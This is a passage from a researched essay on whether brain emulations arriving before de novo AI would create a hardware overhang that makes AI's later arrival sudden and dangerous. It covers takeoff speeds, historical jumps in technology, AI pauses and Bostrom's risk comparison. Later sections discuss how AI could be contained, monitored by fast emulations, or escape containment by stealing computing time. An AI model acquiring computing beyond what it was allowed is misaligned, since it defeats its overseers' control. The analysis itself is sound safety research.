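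Hanson doubts that emulations would teach AI developers very much, and expects such insights to speed up AI by less than a factor of two. Programmers find it hard to learn from someone else's tangled code, and brain circuits would presumably be worse. This comparison applies better to reading the circuits than to experimenting on them. Researchers could copy an emulation, change one kind of synapse in the copy, and run both versions through the same day, which nobody can do with a living brain. Emulation owners would pay for many such experiments even if they had no interest in AI, because each detail they could safely remove would reduce the hardware they need.

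Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects much more from a basic understanding of the brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he describes a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which AI developers could quickly use once somebody understood the broad outline. Emulation doesn't require that understanding, as Sandberg and Bostrom stress in their roadmap, so the first emulations could run for a long time before anyone had it.

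### Ten doublings, or twenty

Some of Hanson's readers expect the emulation era to end almost as soon as it starts. They imagine a million emulated AI researchers, each a hundred times as good as the average researcher and running a million times as fast as a human. That would be 100 billion times the effort of the thousand or so average researchers of the past, so three centuries of progress would take a tenth of a second.

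Hanson's own estimate starts from the past pace of AI research, at which a typical subfield would take two to four centuries to reach human level. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, so three centuries contain 20 doublings. If emulations arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain, which would take ten months in an economy that doubled monthly. Emulations would typically run fast enough to experience a career of a century or more during one doubling, so those ten months would last at least ten centuries for them.

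The era might last twice as long if only half of the emulation economy's growth came from innovation and the other half from making more emulations, because the same progress would then take 20 doublings. Slower improvement in computer chips could lengthen the era further.

Hanson gives several reasons why extra researchers would help less than his readers imagine. Most innovation happens outside formal research. Where people have measured it, the rate of progress seems to grow roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, so four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The same methods would speed up most other fields too, so AI wouldn't pull far ahead of the rest of the economy.

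Diminishing returns alone are not enough to answer the objection. The square root of 100 billion is about 316,000, and at that speedup three centuries of research would still take only eight hours. Hanson's stronger reply is about cost, because a million emulations at a million times human speed need at least as much hardware as a trillion at human speed. Starting from the reference case's one million, the economy would have to double 20 times before it could afford them, even if it did nothing else. Emulations also couldn't run anywhere near that fast on current hardware.

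A rough calculation with more modest assumptions supports Hanson's range. Suppose that 1% of the reference case's emulations work on AI at human speed, that their number doubles every month, and that the remaining research would take a thousand average researchers 150 years. The emulations finish after about 15 doublings if progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, and after seven if it is proportional to that number.

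If computing grows with the economy and emulation software stays the same, a long era leaves an enormous stock for AI:

| Doublings before AI arrives | Emulations | H100-equivalents | AIs that could replace them, at 10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 20 billion | 2 billion |
| 7 | 130 million | 2.6 trillion | 260 billion |
| 10 | 1 billion | 20 trillion | 2 trillion |
| 15 | 33 billion | 660 trillion | 66 trillion |
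| 20 | 1 trillion | 21 quadrillion | 2.1 quadrillion |

Ten doublings multiply the hardware about 1,000-fold, and 20 about a million-fold. The number of AIs per emulation stays at 2,000 throughout, though in practice it would probably fall as emulations came to need less computing. If they needed a hundredth as much, it would fall to 20. The last rows also require extremely efficient chips. At the energy use assumed earlier for the reference case, 20 doublings would take about 75 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

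AI progress since Hanson made his estimate has been much faster than he expected. If reaching human level took three centuries, a typical subfield would cover about 3% of the distance in a decade. In roughly a decade, language models have gone from barely existing to writing working software and contributing to research mathematics. According to the 2026 emulation memo that is the source of the reference case's 20,000-chip figure, general human-level AI will probably arrive within five to ten years.

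This makes a long emulation era much less likely. If AI were ten years away at today's pace and emulations appeared tomorrow, then by Hanson's method two-thirds of a doubling would remain. At monthly doubling, that would take about three weeks, and the stock of hardware would grow only 1.6-fold in that time.

The method may give too short a time, because recent AI progress has depended on computing, which has grown much faster than the economy. Ten more years of growth at the present rate would double computing about 13 times. But if AI needed all of that hardware before it could work, the only surplus would come from training an AI taking more computing than running it. The very large overhangs in the lower rows of the table would occur only if something other than computing delayed AI for a long time.

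### Would weaker AIs use up the surplus?

Even a long lag might not leave much computing unused. Christiano has defended the continuity view, on which developers would use easy advantages such as scale, speed and copying well before AI reached human level, to make up for whatever the AI still did badly. In an emulation economy, AIs that could only check contracts would displace the emulations doing that work, then better AIs would displace bookkeepers, and so on. By the time an AI could do everything, weaker AIs would occupy most of the machines. If each weaker AI used 10 H100-equivalents and the human-level AI needed 100, the total number of AIs would fall when owners switched to the human-level AI. This would be the late but smooth arrival that Sandberg found hard to defend.

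Continuous progress can still be quick if the hardware already exists. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, published by Open Philanthropy, measures progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing. Davidson's best guess is that the largest training run would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to produce AI that could perform all tasks as to produce AI that could perform 20% of them. The model's median time for that increase is three years. If developers in the reference case had trained the weaker AI on 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the world's stock would let them start a training run 1,000 times larger immediately, covering three of the four orders of magnitude. Emulations and weaker AIs would already be using those machines, but the developers would need them only during the training run.

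Byrnes rejects the continuity view more fundamentally. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, and that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. Byrnes argues that the algorithm can't be too complicated, because its design has to fit in the genome and because the brain that evolved on the savannah also invented farming, science and computers. Byrnes guesses that an AI using such an algorithm could learn to a human level, and run at human speed, on about one gaming graphics chip. In that case, the world would already have enough chips for hundreds of millions of these AIs.

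Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to go from its first impressive results to superintelligence with zero to 30 person-years of work, over zero to two years, whereas in AI 2027 the same gap takes millions of person-years of research to close. On Byrnes's estimate, the recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation would be so low that the takeoff would be sharp without any increase in optimization power. Byrnes replies to Christiano that a smooth takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets AI do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and Byrnes can't see what that would be. Years of mediocre AI on every chip wouldn't make the takeoff smooth either, since a far more capable AI could outbid it for the hardware, just as the mediocre AI had outbid emulations.

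If Byrnes is right, emulation hardware would make the takeoff bigger, but it wouldn't be the reason the takeoff was sharp. The hardware might suit the new AI well, since a brain-like algorithm could probably run on chips designed for simulated brains.

The argument depends heavily on a guess about an algorithm that nobody has seen. New methods also usually appear in a poor version first, and developers could combine this algorithm with language models instead of starting again. Byrnes's example of a valuable idea that could stay hidden for decades is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. When the essay came out, nobody had found a proof, although a million-dollar prize had long been on offer. The example shows that a valuable idea can be hard to find, but it doesn't show that AI is missing one.

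In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander thinks that even a new kind of AI would fit the existing trend. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and ChatGPT followed five years later, after companies had spent most of that time scaling up. Now that they have scaled up, a leading company could quickly give a new method enough computing for a model the size of a human brain. Alexander expects progress to continue at the same rate from wherever language models stop. That would be true if the new method were about as efficient as the old one. If it were a thousand times as efficient, the same computing would take it far past that point at once, without the years of scaling up that made the last transition gradual.

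*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (Hadshar and Lintz, 2023) reconstructs the case made by OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for deliberately using up the surplus of computing. Neither Hadshar nor Lintz fully accepts it. On this argument, the surplus is plausibly smaller now than it will be later, so developing AI soon makes a gradual takeoff more likely. A leading company might even do well to use all the available computing, accepting an earlier arrival in exchange for smoother progress. Hadshar and Lintz write that a sudden increase in the supply of computing or a ban on large training runs could enlarge the surplus. Both would happen together if governments held AI back while demand from emulations kept chip production high.

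### Emulation first, with AI held back

As of 2026, that is almost the only way emulation could come first. Sandberg (2014) simulated 100,000 histories in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assuming that emulation arrives once hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. Among the histories in which it arrived, the median date was 2064, half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. Sandberg warns that the results largely reflect his own guesses about each technology.

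In 35% of the histories, neuroscience was the last requirement to be met, and a large surplus of hardware could already exist when emulation started. Shulman and Sandberg's argument would then apply to emulations too, and it would be emulations, not the later AI, that arrived abruptly. Much of the hardware that the later AI could use would have existed even without emulations.

More recent forecasts also put emulation after AI. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically on brain emulation, according to the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues. According to the 2026 memo, it is very unlikely that anyone will have scanned a human brain by the time general human-level AI arrives. Scanning a mouse brain with electron microscopes would take 80 microscope-years, and a human brain is 2,400 times larger. A faster optical method might scan a human brain in 16,000 microscope-years, for about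 $4 billion. Even with superintelligent help, the memo's estimate for a human emulation is at least six months and more likely over a year, because tissue has to soak, neurons have to grow in the laboratory, and researchers would want to test the process on mice first.

Holding AI back would also slow emulation. In one sample of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's tracing errors. At that rate, correcting the tracing of a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, so emulation depends on better AI for tracing neurons. The memo also expects that working out how synapses change over days and weeks will require AI close to human level. To hold AI back without slowing emulation, governments would have to allow AI good enough for neuroscience while preventing the small further step to AI that could replace emulations.

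They would also have to keep the restrictions in place for a long time. After the first emulation ran, it might take another 10 to 17 years for hardware to become cheap enough for emulations to compete with professionals, unless the emulation software improved. If the restrictions had a 10% chance of failing each year, they would have about a 35% chance of lasting ten years and a 17% chance of lasting 17.

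If the restrictions did last, the hardware surplus would differ from the one Shulman and Sandberg described. In their late and sharp case, hardware accumulates because nobody knows how to build the AI. Here, developers would already have the main methods and the published weights of models such as Kimi K3, and would lack only permission. A ban on AI would normally remove much of the reason to build more chips, but emulations would sustain the demand.

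When the ban ended or failed, developers could start with much larger training runs. The reference case has 500 times the hardware assumed for the end of 2026, so the same share of the world's stock would support a run 500 times larger. Suppose, for illustration, that the models of 2026 could perform 20% of tasks. In Davidson's model, AI that could perform every task would then need four orders of magnitude more training compute, and the extra hardware alone would provide 2.7 of them. Four more doublings of the stock would provide nearly all of the rest, even without better algorithms.

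The rules could leave a smaller surplus if they allowed AI up to a fixed level of ability. Owners would then run permitted AIs wherever they were cheaper than emulations, and only jobs above the limit would still need emulations. But the more jobs the permitted AIs could do, the closer their developers would be to an AI that could do the rest.

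## Has a build-up of hardware ever caused a sudden jump?

No emulation economy has ever existed, so the nearest evidence comes from technologies that stalled for a time while the things they depended on kept improving. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search that found one partial example of such a technology then improving suddenly.

### Technologies that stopped and restarted

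AI Impacts looked for overhangs in several hundred graphs from 21 of its own case studies and the 135 entries in the Performance Curve Database, most of which track a product's cost and output over time. To count as an overhang, a technology had to show a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then a rapid catch-up driven by better inputs.

The partial example is the land speed record. Record-breaking stopped in 1939, when the war moved industry to other work, and there was little progress until 1963. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a broader study of jumps in technology, the pace of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. The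 burst lasted only two years, and the record never quite returned to its pre-war trend.

This case resembles an emulation economy in that the aircraft industry paid for jet engines, and racing cars were a negligible part of the market, just as emulations would pay for chips that AI could later use. The engines also took years to reach the racers, because the military wanted them for other uses. But few people spent much money on the land speed record. AI Impacts suggests that if the record had mattered more, someone might have built a jet car sooner and the record would have grown more smoothly.

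The other candidates fit less well. Progress in optical fibre paused and then returned to its old trend, but the pause came from the technology itself, because the next generation of cable needed three design changes at once. Particle accelerators also slowed as each design reached its limits and sped up when a new one appeared. AI Impacts excluded both because it was asking about pauses that governments might impose. That makes its survey less informative about emulations, since de novo AI might arrive late because nobody had the right idea. Even so, fibre caught up through better designs, and there was no stock of unused equipment ready for them.

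Prohibition in the United States looked like a promising example, because industry kept improving while alcohol was illegal. AI Impacts found no usable data on production costs, but Americans drank less just after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price.

A reader of AI Impacts' blog objects that most technologies advance only as fast as research on them does, whereas AI may be held back by the price of computing, which falls whether or not anyone pauses AI research. Software is also much easier to copy than anything in the survey. A finished AI can run on every suitable machine its owner controls, while a better cable has to be manufactured and laid. The lack of clear examples is therefore only weak evidence against an overhang in AI.

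### How often do technologies jump?

The broader study counts jumps from any cause. AI Impacts used Grace's measure, which expresses the size of a jump as years of progress at the earlier rate. It ignored jumps of less than ten years and called those of 100 years or more large.

Of the 38 trends examined, 20 had a jump of at least ten years and 15 had a large one. Many of these could be artefacts of patchy data. Twelve of the 38, or 32%, had a large jump that clearly departed from a well-defined trend. The researchers picked trends they expected to be jumpy, so the share for technology in general is probably lower. Some of the trends cover thousands of years. On average, a trend had one large, clear jump per thousand years, which would be a 2% chance in any 20-year period.

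*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events behind these jumps, including an Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph cables and nuclear weapons. Grace doesn't attribute any of them to a stock of machines built before there was a design that could use them. The closest case may be the Paris Gun of the First World War, which fired shells 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun had perhaps been feasible for some time, but nobody had thought it worth building.

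Two of the ten show how a hidden build-up can produce a jump. Aeroplanes got faster for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. The first to cross non-stop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. If the Wright brothers' first plane had had the range in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Similarly, the first intercontinental missile, in 1957, was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin, because a missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all.

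In an emulation economy, hardware would correspond to the planes' speed and AI software to their range. The number of human-level AIs would stay at zero until the software worked, even if the hardware grew for decades. Grace points out that someone watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted the missile jump. AI hardware would be easy to track, but nobody knows how to measure how much more progress the software needs.

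Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in a trend's pace. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

### New methods on existing chips

AI has also had cases where a new method made use of hardware built for another purpose. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, trained on two graphics chips made for video games, won the annual ImageNet contest for labeling pictures. It mislabeled 16.4% of them, while no other entrant in the contest's first three years got below 25%.

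AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that the jump equalled three to six years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on how error is measured. That is well short of the ten-year threshold, and the estimate rests on only two years of earlier results. Later progress was fast but not instantaneous. The best program did slightly better than a skilled human by 2015, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. Gamers already owned millions of graphics chips in 2012, but running AlexNet on all of them would not have made it better. Researchers had to design larger networks and gather more data. A general-purpose AI worker would be different, because each extra copy could do useful work immediately.

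The transformer brought a jump of similar size in 2017. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers alongside LSTMs, the older kind of network that transformers replaced. They estimate that at the scale of 2017's models, a transformer needed about 1/77 of the computing to perform as well as an LSTM. They also cite an estimate that the computing used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 77-fold gain equals about three years of growth.

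Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in September 2024. Their effect shows up in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. On the day the first one came out, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and its line for older models at 132.6. The older line was rising by about 6 points a year, so the jump equalled roughly nine months of progress. The change of pace was more important, as the best score has since risen by about 14 points a year, in close to a straight line.

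Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds the same pattern, a one-off jump followed by growth two to three times as fast, in three of its four measures. All three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have trained their models hardest. The fourth measure, based on machine-learning problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, shows no acceleration.

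The models of November 2026 beat even the faster trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record. The trend line for that week is at 168, with a 90% interval that ends at about 174, so the model was roughly five months early and near the top of that interval. They say AI's own contributions to research could be speeding up progress, but caution that this is a single data point. Epoch AI had also just changed its scoring method, which moved scores by about one point on average. A high score also doesn't mean that a model can do all of an employee's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models at the top of the index on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

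This smoothness is only limited evidence that a build-up of hardware wouldn't cause a jump. At 14 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would take 140 points, but the index rose by only 48 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Fable 5.2. A field that moves this fast will hardly ever produce a ten-year jump, however dramatic its progress looks. More importantly, AI companies have used new chips as they arrived, so their record shows what happens when hardware and software grow together, whereas the overhang argument is about hardware that grows first.

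### How much comes from hardware?

If extra computing has driven most of AI's progress, a sudden increase in computing should cause a large jump. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Better algorithms have reduced the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year.

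Those rates allow a rough estimate for the reference case, whose hardware could support a training run 500 times larger than today's:

years of progress gained = log 500 / log(5 × yearly gain from algorithms)

The result is 2.7 years if algorithms improve twofold a year and 1.8 years if they improve sixfold. At the recent pace of progress, that would add 26 to 38 points to the Capabilities Index as soon as the run finished, about five times the surprise that Fable 5.2 caused. The estimate assumes that developers could find enough training data and that their methods would still work at that scale. It covers only how capable the AI would be, not the number of copies.

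The contributions of hardware and algorithms are hard to separate, partly because the split depends on what one compares. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress by how much less computing a later model needs to match an earlier one, and by how much more a model can do with the same amount of computing. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 80–90% of the performance differences between leading models to the computing used in training. Algorithms matter much more for making cheap models that match last year's expensive ones. This suggests that surplus hardware would help frontier developers most.

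Some apparent algorithmic progress may also depend on hardware. An earlier study estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small model to measure each one's effect, the improvements they tested added up to less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest seems to come from methods that help more as models grow. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 8-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. They attribute 88% of the gains they can account for to two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data.

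These results come from models with at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models are extrapolations. If the extrapolations are right, the same new idea would help more in a world with more hardware, and the estimate of 1.8 to 2.7 years would be too low.

### Would pausing AI create an overhang?

A similar argument comes up in the debate over pausing AI. If governments banned progress in AI for five years while chips kept improving, developers could train far larger models than before as soon as the ban ended, and several years of progress might arrive at once. Society would have no time to get used to the intermediate systems, and safety researchers would have no chance to study them. Sam Altman's case for using up surplus computing is a version of this argument.

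The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that calls for a halt to superintelligence development, rejects the argument. Its page *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* argues that keeping all the hardware busy wouldn't guarantee gradual change. An AI that used much of the world's computing power might be clever enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand faster and smarter AIs could soon follow. There should be plenty of room for such improvements, since a data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. If training takes most of the hardware, the surplus will appear anyway when the training run ends.

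If Anyone Builds It also argues that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want, and that building more AIs sooner won't solve this. Finally, it points out that Altman went on to build far more computing capacity, which is the opposite of using up a surplus. That is a fair criticism of Altman, but it doesn't affect whether a pause would create an overhang. In its replies about algorithms and training, the book accepts that spare hardware is dangerous and denies only that racing ahead would get rid of it.

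AI Impacts doubts that AI would leap ahead after a pause. Temporary bans tend to be extended, and they rarely end completely. In 1974 American scientists agreed to stop all experiments with recombinant DNA. Guidelines replaced the ban a year later, and the rules are still stricter than before the ban. Investors and students also gradually leave a field that governments have closed once. AI developers buy a large share of advanced chips, so chips would improve more slowly without them. AI Impacts still considers an overhang plausible, but thinks it more likely that AI progress would resume at its old pace or a slower one.

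In the LessWrong discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, one reader offers a military counterexample. A 1922 treaty restricted warship building, and the United States built few for years, while aircraft kept improving. After Japan attacked, the American carrier fleet grew about eightfold in four years. The survey's author checked the data on naval tonnage and found it unreliable, in places by a factor of ten. Another participant objected that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and wouldn't have had that many in peacetime even without the treaty. The example is better evidence of what an emergency budget can do than of an overhang, though a government that feared a rival's AI might spend the same way.

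The same reader argues that developers would spend a pause working on whatever the rules still allowed, such as small models, specialized chips and software for connecting AI to robots, and that the gains from all of this work would arrive together when the pause ended. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that if the most valuable methods show their full advantage only in large models, developers restricted to small ones could overlook or underrate those methods until the pause ended.

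An emulation economy would differ from a pause in ways that mostly make an overhang more likely. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year through a five-year pause, it would become about 120 times larger. If the loss of AI customers cut growth to 1.4-fold a year, it would become only five times larger. Demand from emulations would prevent that slowdown. A loss of talent also wouldn't matter as much, because an owner who wanted more AI researchers could copy the ones who remained. The point about bans applies better, because if only the law were holding AI back, the rules might loosen gradually, and AI might then take over the emulations' hardware a little at a time.

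The two cases also need different comparisons. After a pause, AI might advance unusually fast and still be behind where it would have been without the pause, as the reader who raised the naval example concedes. A world with emulations might be behind only in AI software, and it could have more hardware and far more researchers than a world that had never built them.

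## Does the overhang overturn Bostrom's judgement on emulation first?

Emulations would leave more hardware for AI, but they could also prepare for AI and monitor it. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concludes that AI's arrival would probably be less risky if emulations already existed. He finds it very unclear whether going through both transitions would be safer than going straight to AI. The overhang argument challenges his claim about AI's arrival, and if it succeeds, going through both transitions also looks worse overall.

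### Two dangerous arrivals

If AI comes first, the world may face only one dangerous transition. Mature AI would make emulations obsolete, except as a way to preserve particular people. Emulations wouldn't make AI obsolete, because Bostrom expects AI to be the more powerful technology in the end. A world that starts with emulations therefore has to survive their arrival and then the arrival of AI. A note to the chapter gives the total risk:

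total risk = p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that the arrival of emulations causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent, and p₂ is the probability that AI causes one if the world has survived that far.

Bostrom expects emulations to lower the risk from AI partly because they would be fast and might far outnumber biological people. AI would then have less of an advantage over the minds trying to control it, and its arrival would be less explosive. He calls this "not too weighty", since AI could still be far ahead of emulations. It would matter more if the emulations were also smarter than most people, for example because their makers had copied only the most able people. Bostrom thinks controlling a superintelligent AI depends more on foresight and theory than on trial and error, so exceptional minds should help more with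 controlling AI than with building it.

The project that made the first emulations could also use its lead to work on controlling AI. In Bostrom's example, the project is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and its emulations are cooperative, patient and concerned about safety. Running at 100,000 times human speed, they could do fifty thousand years of work on the problem before they faced any competition. The project might even form a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single power at the top of the world order, and could then give the emulations as long as they needed.

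These advantages have to make up for the added risk p₁. Bostrom thinks developing emulation first should appeal only to someone who is quite pessimistic about whether biological humans could manage the arrival of AI.

### What Bostrom says about overhang

Earlier in the same chapter, Bostrom argues that rapid progress in hardware makes a fast takeoff more likely. When chips improve quickly, programmers spend less time exploring what each generation can do, so the first successful AI is more likely to arrive when hardware is already well beyond the minimum that AI needs. He also suggests that emulations might arrive with less overhang than AI, because they need more computing power. But when he compares the risk from AI with and without emulations, he doesn't consider the hardware that an emulation economy would have built.

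Bostrom (2026) has since described a similar danger in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which lists a build-up of hardware and algorithms among the ways a pause in AI development could backfire. Holding AI back while emulations paid for more and more computers could backfire in the same way.

In the 2014 account, the most obvious way an overhang affects risk is by giving people less time to respond during the takeoff. But Bostrom doesn't think a faster takeoff is always riskier. He distinguishes dangers that accumulate for as long as a situation lasts, such as the danger of nuclear war, from the danger of getting through a particular step, such as crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the risk. If a takeoff is going to be fast anyway, it may hardly matter whether it lasts twenty milliseconds or twenty hours, because the outcome depends on what people prepared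 beforehand. Extra hardware therefore does the most harm if it shortens a takeoff from several years to several weeks.

Containing the AI would also be harder. One safeguard is to keep a dangerous system from spreading to enough computers to improve itself. This works less well when each processor can do more, and in an emulation economy the AI would need only a tiny share of the machines. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, judge that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their property rights in computing time, and more destabilizing if computing time were easy to steal. The same should be true of AI that arrives later, because an AI that can steal computing time doesn't have to outbid anyone for the surplus.

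Cheap computing would help small projects too. A three-month training run on 20 million H100-equivalents would cost about $88 billion at $2 per chip-hour. At the 1 cent that emulations could afford in the reference case, it would cost $440 million, which many more companies and governments could afford. Bostrom thinks this may add to the danger if larger projects are more likely to solve the control problem and to have acceptable goals. In a note, he allows for an exception if control is extremely difficult and a project's ability has little to do with its size, because some small project might then happen to have the rare skill required.

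Bostrom also sees a possible benefit in a faster takeoff, which makes a singleton more likely. A singleton could prevent wars and other coordination failures after superintelligence arrives, so anyone who considers those failures the main danger might accept a riskier takeoff. Even if the overhang made AI more explosive, then, the world wouldn't necessarily be worse off.

### Could emulations keep up?

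If AI went from human level to far beyond it in a week, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that week as about 19 years, long enough to notice a problem, argue about it and try several remedies. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* lists this among the reasons to hurry emulation. If nobody can prove in advance that an AI is safe, people will have to control it as they go along, which is easier if they are numerous and fast compared with the AI.

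But fast emulations need a lot of hardware. If an emulation at human speed needs 20,000 H100-equivalents, one that runs 1,000 times faster would need about 20 million.

| Speedup | One-week takeoff feels like | Six-month lead feels like | H100-equivalents per emulation | Emulations on the reference case's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 weeks | 2.5 years | 20,000 | 1 million |
| 100 | 1.9 years | 50 years | 2 million | 10,000 |
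| 1,000 | 19 years | 500 years | 20 million | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,900 years | 50,000 years | 2 billion | 10 |

According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the chips that hold an emulation in memory could already run it at up to five times human speed, so the first row needs no extra hardware. Scaling up from that speed would cut the hardware in the other rows to a fifth.

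No number of present-day chips could reach the higher speeds. In the memo's design, the neuron equations advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and every chip must finish one step before any can start the next. At 100 times human speed, each step can last only a microsecond, about the time a message takes to cross the network and return. At 100,000 times human speed, each step can last only a nanosecond, in which light travels 30 centimetres. Two billion of today's chips wouldn't fit in that space. Much more compact hardware might come closer, and a leaner emulation might manage with longer steps, but Bostrom's figure describes a technology far more advanced than the first emulations.

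The AI would also run on the improved hardware. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, points out that emulations would speed up as computers did. A biological programmer sees computers get faster every year, but to an emulation their speed would seem about the same, which would make it easier to keep track of experimental AI programs. This works as long as only the chips improve. If somebody finds AI software that does the same thinking with a thousandth of the computing, the AI would get faster while the emulations stayed at the same speed. In AI 2027, superintelligent AIs think 50 times as fast as people. In a one-week takeoff, each would do almost a year of thinking, while an emulation running at five times human speed would do five weeks.

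Emulations could try to make up for this with numbers, but AIs would need less hardware to do the same amount of thinking. If both run at the same speed and the efficiency gap is 2,000-fold, AIs would do as much thinking as all the emulations once they had 0.05% of the machines. With a 200-fold gap, they would need 0.5%. The size of the hardware stock doesn't change these shares, because a larger stock would also run more emulations to watch the AIs.

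The total does matter, though, because biological people would be watching as well. The reference case's million emulations would add very little to a world of more than 8 billion people, but their machines could run 2 billion AIs. Bostrom's argument from numbers gets its force from emulations outnumbering people, as he imagines, but the hardware needed for that also creates the overhang. It would take about 160 trillion H100-equivalents, which could instead run 16 trillion AIs at 10 H100-equivalents each.

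Overseers can supervise an AI without doing as much thinking as it does, because checking work is often quicker than doing it, and a few guards can watch many prisoners. Emulations would also have the machines first, so they could run the first AIs slowly, on a small and isolated share of the hardware, and look for problems before allowing more. Their best protection would be to decide how much computing power AI gets, so control over the hardware would matter more than speed or numbers. Biological people who owned the machines could protect themselves in the same way.

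### Six months' head start

Bostrom's lead would begin on the day the first emulations ran, before an emulation economy had built anything. The memo assumes a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, which is a fiftieth of what one emulation would need to run at 100,000 times human speed. A project with 1% of that stock could run 20 emulations at five times human speed. In six months they would do 50 years of work between them, as much as a research group of a hundred people but far less than a civilization. They could all be copies of the best safety researcher alive, which might make their work a good deal more valuable.

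The lead could be worth much more if hardware were already abundant when emulations arrived, a condition Salamon makes explicit. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. With enough hardware to run emulations at 1,000 times human speed, a lead that long would give them 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures. But abundant hardware would benefit AI even more. The 2 billion H100-equivalents needed to run one of Bostrom's fast emulations could run 200 million AIs. If the emulations' work leaked, or if a rival found the AI software in the meantime, the lead would be lost while the hardware overhang remained.

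Extra thinking time may also be less useful than it sounds. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* considers a sealed room from the cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*, in which a year passes for every day outside, and finds surprisingly few uses for it. A research team locked in the room can't order a missing part or ask an outside expert, and it may spend months on a mistake that an outsider would have spotted at once. Emulations would avoid much of this. They wouldn't age, and they could use the internet, work on something else while waiting for a reply, and slow down when there was nothing to do.

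They would still have to wait for anything that happens at its own pace. Computer scientists describe this limit with Amdahl's law:

overall speedup = 1 / (share that can't be sped up + remaining share / speedup)

If a tenth of safety research can't be sped up, even infinitely fast researchers would finish only ten times faster, and Bostrom's fifty thousand years would shrink to five years. If the share is a hundredth, they would shrink to 50 years. Experiments on large AI systems could easily take up that much of the work. A three-month training run would feel like 250 years to an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed.

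Bostrom seems to have changed his mind about how much safety research depends on experiments. In 2014 he expected trial and error to play quite a limited role. In his 2026 paper he assumes that safety progress is fastest in the weeks or months just after a highly capable AI is built, when researchers can test the real system. If that is right, a head start spent on theory is worth less than a pause between finishing an AI and releasing it. Emulations could help by fitting more thinking into a short pause. The overhang would make the pause harder to sustain, because every month of waiting would leave an enormous amount of valuable hardware doing less profitable work.

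### How safe would the arrival of emulations be?

Bostrom's total also depends on p₁, and some of his colleagues were more optimistic about it than he was. In a mailing-list message, *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, Sandberg (2011) reported that most of the conclusions reached so far at his institute in Oxford favoured emulation over AI. He argued that human motives are unreliable, but people know roughly what they are like and have long built societies out of untrustworthy humans. Police and markets could restrain emulations, but nothing comparable could restrain a single superintelligent AI. Sandberg also thought a sudden takeoff much less likely with emulations, because a brain's design is messy and takes a lot of computation to run. An owner could add copies or speed, but making emulations more intelligent would take a long time by the standards of their own society.

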